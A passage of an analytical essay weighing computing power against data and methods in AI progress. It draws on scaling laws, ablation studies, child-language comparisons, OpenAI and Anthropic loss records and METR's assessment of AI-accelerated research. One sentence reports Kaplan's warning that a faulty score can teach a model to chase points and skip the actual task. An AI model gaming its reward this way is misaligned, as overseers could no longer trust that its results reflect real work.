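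The larger value of machine search is in finding other shortcuts. A search is run once, but the method it finds can save computing power in every later training run. If the 3,000 processor-hours in Epoch AI's test were on H100 chips, they amounted to at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A 1% saving on a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 400 times as much. A laboratory could therefore run hundreds of failed searches for every success and still save computing power, provided that a method found on small models still works on large ones.

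That proviso matters because the agents' most reliable gains so far have been adjustments to particular small models. Still, machine search can already use computing power to find better methods for problems with a quick, clear score. This gives some support to reading (c), on which brain-scale hardware makes the remaining research easy, but only for research on such problems. If human-level intelligence needs a learning method very different from today's, searching for that method would be more like Epoch AI's test than the speedrun.

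## Experiments that separate computing power from data and methods

Each new generation of language models has had more computing power, more data and better methods than the one before, so we can't tell from the models' success which of the three was responsible. Some researchers have separated them by changing one and holding the others fixed. Their experiments are the most direct test of reading (b), the view that brain-scale hardware, a simple learning rule and plentiful data are enough for human-level intelligence.

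### What ten times more computing power buys

A language model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that describes how. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of many training runs. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

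Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in 2022, and Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its constants in 2024. With the corrected constants, a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens has a loss of

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53.

Suppose the model's developers now get ten times as much computing power. If they can also get more text, they can make the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger. If they can't, all the extra computing power has to go into a larger model.

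| Computing power | Loss if model and data both grow | Loss if the data stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 times as much | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 100 times | 2.13 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 times | 2.03 | 2.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.82 | 2.17 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power helps almost as much without new text as with it. After that, without new text, the gains from a larger model shrink quickly. Unlimited computing power with 20 billion tokens of text gives a worse result than 100 times the original computing power with more text.

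In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that favoured putting most extra computing power into larger models. Hoffmann's group later found that model size and training data should grow together, with about 20 tokens per weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error in the earlier law partly to the small models Kaplan's group used and to the weights it left out of its counts.

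Developers no longer follow that ratio closely either. They often train on as many as 2,000 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Newer laws also cover repeated text, whereas the 2022 formula assumes that every token is new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the same text is repeated in training. Beyond some point, more repetition does more harm than good, and developers do better to use the computing power for a larger model.

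*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the data term. It uses two properties of the training text to predict how fast loss falls as the amount of text grows. These are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of what came before. The predictions closely matched training runs on two datasets. If this holds more widely, faster hardware won't change the rate at which more text helps models of this kind.

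### Old methods on larger computers

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods had cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But those models differed in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models and changed one method at a time.

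Most of the changes cut the computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

The exception was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

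Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's better balance of model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. An LSTM trained with the 2023 budget would therefore do no better than a 2023 method trained with about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

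These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Researchers have also put much more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

If the pattern is right, the credit is harder to divide between hardware and ideas. The transformer was a new idea, but much of its value appeared only on large computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if developers kept training the same kind of modern transformer on ever larger machines, its measured advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even if nobody improved the method.

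The result supports reading (c), on which hardware makes the remaining research easy, because an idea that matters greatly at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. It gives less support to reading (b), because although more computing power can make up for a missing idea, doing so here took 8 times as much at small scale and hundreds of times as much at large scale.

### Six years of datasets and model recipes

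Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple choice.

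At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as 12.0 times more computing power, and six years of improvements in model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so developers did not need a particular recipe to benefit from a particular dataset.

The factor of 3.7 fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' results. Transformers were already standard in 2019, so Patel and Han measured only the later refinements, which Gundlach and colleagues also found to be small. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or just under 1.9 a year. That is well below the threefold yearly gain that made Cotra's forecast too slow. The difference may be because the experiment was small and covered only pretraining.

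Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making larger amounts of computing power usable. As training runs grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Many innovations prevent these failures, so they bring little benefit in runs too small to have them. GPT-6 Astra's training run was an estimated 90 million or more times as large as the biggest in this experiment.

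Better data may also help large models less than small ones. A small model has little capacity, and poor text wastes much of it. A large model may be able to learn from nearly any text, and strict filtering would leave it with too little training data.

For reading (b), "plentiful data" includes a good deal of research and engineering. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The better 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Much of this work, however, consists of trying out a filter and measuring the result, which more computing power makes easier.

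### Unlimited computing power with a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues tested how far computing power can replace data. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, by the estimate they cite, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens, roughly as much language as a person encounters before adulthood, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach, however much computation it took.

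With the usual training method, extra computing power soon stopped helping. The models overfit, learning accidental details of the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. A model with 300 million weights got worse if it was trained on the same text too many times, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then made weight decay up to 30 times stronger. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which discourages a model from relying on details that appear only once or twice. Larger models now did steadily better, and the results fitted the formula

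L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. At 1.4 billion weights the second term is already down to about 0.035, so even an infinitely large model could improve the loss by only that much.

Their other change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, which researchers call ensembling. They extrapolated that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Five models that they actually trained, with 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

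Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, give a simplified mathematical model of why ensembling helps and why the benefit runs out. For K models that learn from the same data, the expected error is

shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/K.

The shared error is the part of the error that all the models have in common, partly because they learned from the same examples. If one model has an error of 1 and the shared part is 0.6, four models combined have an error of 0.7 and a hundred have 0.604. Adding more models cannot bring the error below 0.6.

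Yang and colleagues also trained real language models on 10 to 100 million tokens. Loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes through the text and then rose. Four models together did better than one model twice as wide that took the same computation to train. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a further improvement from hiding some of the input during training, combined with weight decay.

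In Kim and colleagues' experiment, computing power replaced about four-fifths of the text. Their fitted curves suggest it would replace a similar share of a larger text supply, though they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. But the computing power was useful only with the right methods. Ensembling and weight decay are old and simple, which gives some support to reading (b). Still, developers who just ran the standard recipe for longer would have gained nothing from them.

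### Training on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, researchers train a language model on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. A harder version allows 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the 100-million-word limit and adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed several years of results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* and found that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and their combined judgements score 96%.

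The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. After training on 10 million words, a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It was hardly better than chance at recognising correctly formed questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Children seem to reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. Most of the models also had an advantage over children, because they were trained on the same text several times.

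Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked best in the 2025 contest. Teams that used more computation did not reliably score higher in the two main text-only categories. However, the organisers had just limited models to ten passes through the training text, which weakens this result as evidence against computing power. They set the limit partly because more passes had improved results the year before, giving an advantage to teams with larger computers. The contest models are also tiny, so their results don't show what a brain-sized network would learn from the same words.

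Grammar may be easier to learn than meaning or knowledge of the world. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. The models' performance on grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their performance on meaning and world knowledge improved more slowly than that of models trained on artificial text.

Children also seem to become better learners as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and 10% more experience would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3, and even the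 lowest means that 10% more experience multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

On a comparable measure, language models trained on up to 24 million words from recorded conversations with children stayed close to 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. Frank suggests that children use the language they already know to work out new words, and that their memory and processing speed also improve as they grow. The data came from parents' reports and can't show how much each factor contributes. If maturation accounts for most of the acceleration, we can learn less from it about the brain's learning rule.

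### Does evolution count as pretraining?

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) put the gap between the two at four or five orders of magnitude. This gap has not closed since. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates that the average person has encountered about 350 million words by college age, while large open models have trained on as many as 40 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many.

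Dwarkesh Patel, who also worked on the dataset experiment, gives a ratio close to a million in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, comparing 200 million tokens for a person with tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models. Both ratios overstate the gap for any single skill, because these models learn about far more subjects than any person does. But the BabyLM results show that a gap remains even when models and children get similar numbers of words.

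Zador argued that people inherit a head start, which may explain why they need less data than deep learning systems to learn a task. A LessWrong post, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, adds that people also draw on what they learned in childhood. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already had about 16 years of experience with moving objects.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters or keys. People then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. In a smaller version of the game, most of these changes hardly affected a learning program, which had never relied on knowing what the objects were.

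*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* goes further and treats training as the counterpart of evolution, and the use of a trained model as the counterpart of a person's lifetime. On this view, the fair comparison is between a child and a model that has already been trained. Today's trained models can often pick up a new notation from one example.

Patel disagrees. Because of the genomic bottleneck, he thinks evolution supplied learning settings and goals, while the equivalent of training the weights happens during life. He adds that even trained models need hundreds of human experts to master a new professional skill, whereas an educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred teachers.

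Even on Patel's account, evolution may have needed an enormous search to find those settings. That possibility doesn't support reading (b), which relies on researchers' existing learning rules. Patel's point about new skills is harder to answer by appealing to evolution, because it compares people and models after both have had a general education.

Sensory experience is another candidate. The LessWrong post estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text datasets contain. Byrnes replied in the comments that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory data by his estimate, yet people who are born blind, or who are deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as others. Most of that data therefore can't be essential to intelligence.

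The post also points to the size of the brain, which has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest models are rumoured to have weights. Larger models need less data, but the scaling law limits how much less. When developers divide computing power in the best way between model and data, the two terms in the formula are about equal. An infinitely large model removes the first term, so the data term can double without changing the loss. With the corrected constants, that allows

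2^(1/0.366) ≈ 6.6

times less data. Patel gets about 10 from the original constants.

Multiplying 6.6 by the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues gives about 34, though this probably counts some of the saving twice. If the gap is 100,000, a factor of about 3,000 is still unexplained. Part of that factor may come from the breadth of what models learn. The rest suggests that people learn in a way the formula does not describe, although nobody has tested the formula on a brain-sized network with a childhood's worth of text.

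### Making data with computing power

Developers can also use computing power to produce new training data. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns how related documents in a dataset differ, then writes new documents based on the existing ones. According to the LessWrong post, the method achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

A program can also learn a simulator of its surroundings and practise inside it. Dreamer 4 learned one for the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then became the first program to obtain diamonds, a difficult goal in the game, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

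Another program, EfficientZero V2, played each of 26 Atari games for only about two hours, and its median score was above the human level. But in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and players have to explore, it scored 100 points, while people score about 70,000. Extra practice in a simulator does little for a program that never discovers which actions earn rewards.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming has a similar limit. Patel describes it as using computing power to find good data, because an automatic check picks out the model's successful attempts. It works only if the model already succeeds sometimes and a computer can check the results, so developers still pay experts to write examples and marking schemes for many other skills.

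Reading (b) is therefore most plausible for skills that people have written about extensively or that a computer can check. For these skills, known learning rules can turn more computing power into better performance over a wide range. When data is scarce and there is no good simulator or check, the experiments suggest that extra computing power can substitute for having a few times as much data, but then stops helping. Further improvement would require a method that learns more from each example, and none of these experiments shows that a larger computer would give today's methods that ability.

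However, a model may not need to learn as efficiently as a person to do the same work. Patel points out that a company pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, so it can afford a process that would take a person many lifetimes. The inefficiency matters most in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs and expects demand for human engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

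## The record of frontier AI models and how researchers read it

The experiments that separate the effects of computing power from those of data and methods used small models. The strongest models of 2026 provide evidence about today's methods at a far larger scale, but under far less controlled conditions.

### What the strongest models can do

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies seeing that work.

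In software, METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The professionals who set the comparison times have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the tasks are self-contained, so the times are closer to those of a newcomer to the code than of someone who already knows it.

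Scores on reasoning tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar environments without explaining the rules. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

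The developers of these models used huge amounts of computing power and every shortcut they could, including gradient descent, the transformer, human-made text, practice on tasks with automatic scoring and help from earlier models. As with GPT-3, we can't tell from the results alone how much each contributed, though the companies' own measurements help somewhat.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

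Companies rarely publish the pretraining loss of their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI did so for 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained why in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants AI developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety limits.

OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

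Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, where Cotra now works, fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model that had already reached 0.732.

Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in computing power should instead bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss. In the 2022 formula, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the loss that remains above the lowest possible value.

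The slower line also averages a period of faster improvement with a long stall. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it was still 0.902 for OpenAI's o3, released two years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Part of the sevenfold contrast therefore comes from the stall that preceded the fast fall of 2026.

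### Explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which suggests an ordinary explanation that *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls the hypothesis to beat. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra also leave enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

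A rough calculation supports this. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had already reached 0.876, so the fall from there to 0.761 took 21 months. How much more effective compute this needed depends on the lowest possible loss for this text. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows such limits. He expects models to reach 0.68, so he must think the limit is lower. The 2022 formula implies about 50 times as much effective compute if the limit is 0.65, but only about 5 times as much if it is 0.4. At the growth rate Alexander reported, 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 60-fold in 21 months.

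Measured from GPT-4.5, the fall doesn't require unusually fast progress. But the formula's constants come from much smaller models trained on other text, so this only shows that gw's explanation is possible.

gw's account includes more computing power, which surely contributed. GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated to have used tens of times as much computation as GPT-4's. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP in place of dates, which would do much to separate the effect of hardware from that of methods. OpenAI has not published one.

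The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was. That could explain some of the flat period but not the drop in 2026, which came long after the change. The use of code as the test text is a bigger concern, because a developer who adds more code to the training data will get a lower loss on code even if the model gets no better at anything else.

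AI may also have helped design the new methods. Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances could come as soon as 2027. Since he puts these advances in the future, AI's ideas were probably not the main cause of the fall OpenAI had already recorded.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded with its own record in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. A Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures from its charts. Anthropic's losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the changes in loss are worth comparing.

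| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The released models hardly show the sharp drop in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.031 a year if we date Fable 5.2 to September, as in the news report, or 0.022 if we date it to Anthropic's announcement in November. Using the unreleased model instead of Fable 5.2 gives about 0.043 a year, but this makes progress look faster than it was because it mixes release dates with the date of a model still inside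 the company.

Anthropic's record therefore fits gw's explanation of OpenAI's. Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, loss fell 13% from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The percentages are only loosely comparable because the test texts differ, but the two companies seem to have made similar progress over the whole period, with most of OpenAI's coming quickly at the end.

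Anthropic also gave some of the information Raschka wanted when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. The forum guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 is therefore at least 13 times too high, unless that model is an exception. By Cotra's estimates, 10²⁶ FLOP is only 100 times the computation a human brain does while growing up, and evolution used a million billion times more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

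Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that the size of a training run is no longer a good guide to a model's ability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and later stages of training all need it. This is close to reading (c), on which hardware makes the remaining research easy, except that researchers now use the hardware to find and prepare better methods as well as to run them. Kaplan's view counts against expecting a training run of some particular size to produce human-level intelligence.

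### A new stage of training

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Anthropic compares models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On the public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's scores for the same models.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
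|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher, a larger gap than between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. o3 also outscored GPT-4.5, which predicted text better. Scores at Anthropic also rose without better text prediction. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a text-prediction loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

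Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. Longer reasoning also takes more computation per answer, so the gain isn't due to training alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

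Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models appeared. These models brought a single jump in performance, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the faster growth of its index to April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration.

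The success of reinforcement learning seems to only partly support reading (b), hardware plus a known learning rule. The rule is decades old and simple in the same sense as gradient descent, but people have to supply the tasks and put a good deal of design into the scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this purpose, and Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task properly.

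In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Nobody knows whether the same share holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, pretraining and everything else have recently contributed about equally to progress.

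Pachocki thinks other methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is consistent with his view, because reinforcement learning may have drawn out abilities that the base model already had. Gan and Isola's finding that even random changes to a trained model can improve it also supports his view. But if he is right, GPT-4o contained a lot of ability that nobody had yet managed to use, and drawing it out took a new stage of training rather than a bigger model.

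### How much AI sped up the research

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation inside Anthropic of how much the company's own models were speeding up its work. Anthropic's capability scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thinks AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

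This is surprising given the loss figures. At Anthropic, capability gains accelerated while the loss of released models fell at a fairly steady rate. At OpenAI, loss fell about seven times as fast, but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. One possible reason is that equal changes in loss or in capability scores need not correspond to equal changes in ability. Another is that much of Anthropic's improvement came after pretraining.

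Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this material could help its competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if only research sped up, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, research labour would have to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, though people often judge their own productivity poorly.

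Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up will also buy more computing power for their experiments. His model makes progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. He infers this growth partly from Anthropic's incentives, so his estimate is a reason to doubt the 80% figure but not a firm replacement for it.

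Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling driven mainly by labour already rules out the strongest claims that research will stall without more hardware. The doubling does not rule out that hardware will become the bottleneck later, or that some algorithms work only at larger scales, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. He also attributes some of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while regardless of who did the research.

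If AI did cause much of the speed-up, computing power has begun to produce the research that the sceptics said was missing. That supports reading (c), but only for the period after people had built models good enough to do research.

### A survey of AI researchers

Unlike these measurements, expert judgement can draw on failed experiments and unpublished results, but researchers can be wrong as a group.

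In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in its report on the future of AI research. About 67% of them worked in academia and 19% in corporate research. Among respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence.

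This is clear evidence that scaling optimism was a minority view among the people who answered. However, they were not a random sample of AI researchers, and few people anywhere had worked on the largest models. Respondents may also have interpreted "current approaches" differently, some as pretraining on text alone and others as including reinforcement learning and every small improvement to both. Someone could also answer "very unlikely" while expecting researchers to find the missing method within a year. So the answers count against reading (b) but are little evidence about (c).

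Later results don't settle who was right. Models have improved enormously since the survey through both larger training runs and better methods, and a respondent could reasonably regard those methods as new. Researchers would need to repeat the survey with a more precise question.

### Researchers who think something is missing

Four prominent researchers explained their doubts in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025. They disagree about what is missing, and each has a different view of what evolution contributed.

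Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform everything. He was most bothered that models generalise far worse than people do, for example by scoring well on hard tests and then making simple mistakes in ordinary work.

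Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given us a large head start in seeing and moving. But our ancestors did not read, program or do advanced mathematics, yet people learn these skills quickly and reliably. He takes this as a sign that humans have a better learning method, not just better starting knowledge. He also suggests that evolution built in emotions that let us sense whether we are doing well long before the final result.

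The argument from recent skills is good but not decisive, since inherited abilities for language and planning could also help with mathematics. The results of 2026 partly fit his forecast. OpenAI's progress resumed when it combined accumulated research with larger computers, roughly as he described. But the Navier–Stokes proof and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models could get much further than many people expected without learning as efficiently as humans.

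Richard Sutton regards large language models as a dead end, which may surprise readers of his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He thinks so because they learn to imitate what people say rather than to achieve goals in the world. In his view, intelligence needs a goal, feedback on whether an action worked, and learning that continues throughout life. He compares this more to an animal learning over its lifetime than to evolution. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

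The gains from reinforcement learning support Sutton's belief that models should learn from the results of their own actions. They also count against his conclusion, since the successful systems started from language models. He had allowed that starting from a language model might work in principle, but expected developers to become too attached to human knowledge and lose to systems that learn from experience alone. No such system had overtaken language models by December 2026. However, the success of language models on tasks with automatic scoring does not answer his point about lifelong learning.

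Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, thought that human-level systems were about a decade away. He listed continual learning and reliable computer use among the missing abilities. He called pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already shaped its brain. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they get their starting point by training models to imitate text from the internet. He said the result is more like a ghost than an animal. He also suspected that models remember too much, and that removing some of their knowledge would leave a better core for reasoning.

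Karpathy also criticized reinforcement learning, which typically rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. It therefore gets little information from each attempt, which is also why evolution strategies are inefficient. In October 2025 he said coding agents had been of little use for his own small language-model project, but five months later he released autoresearch, which depends on one. The growth in METR's time horizons since then also makes a decade look cautious, at least for software.

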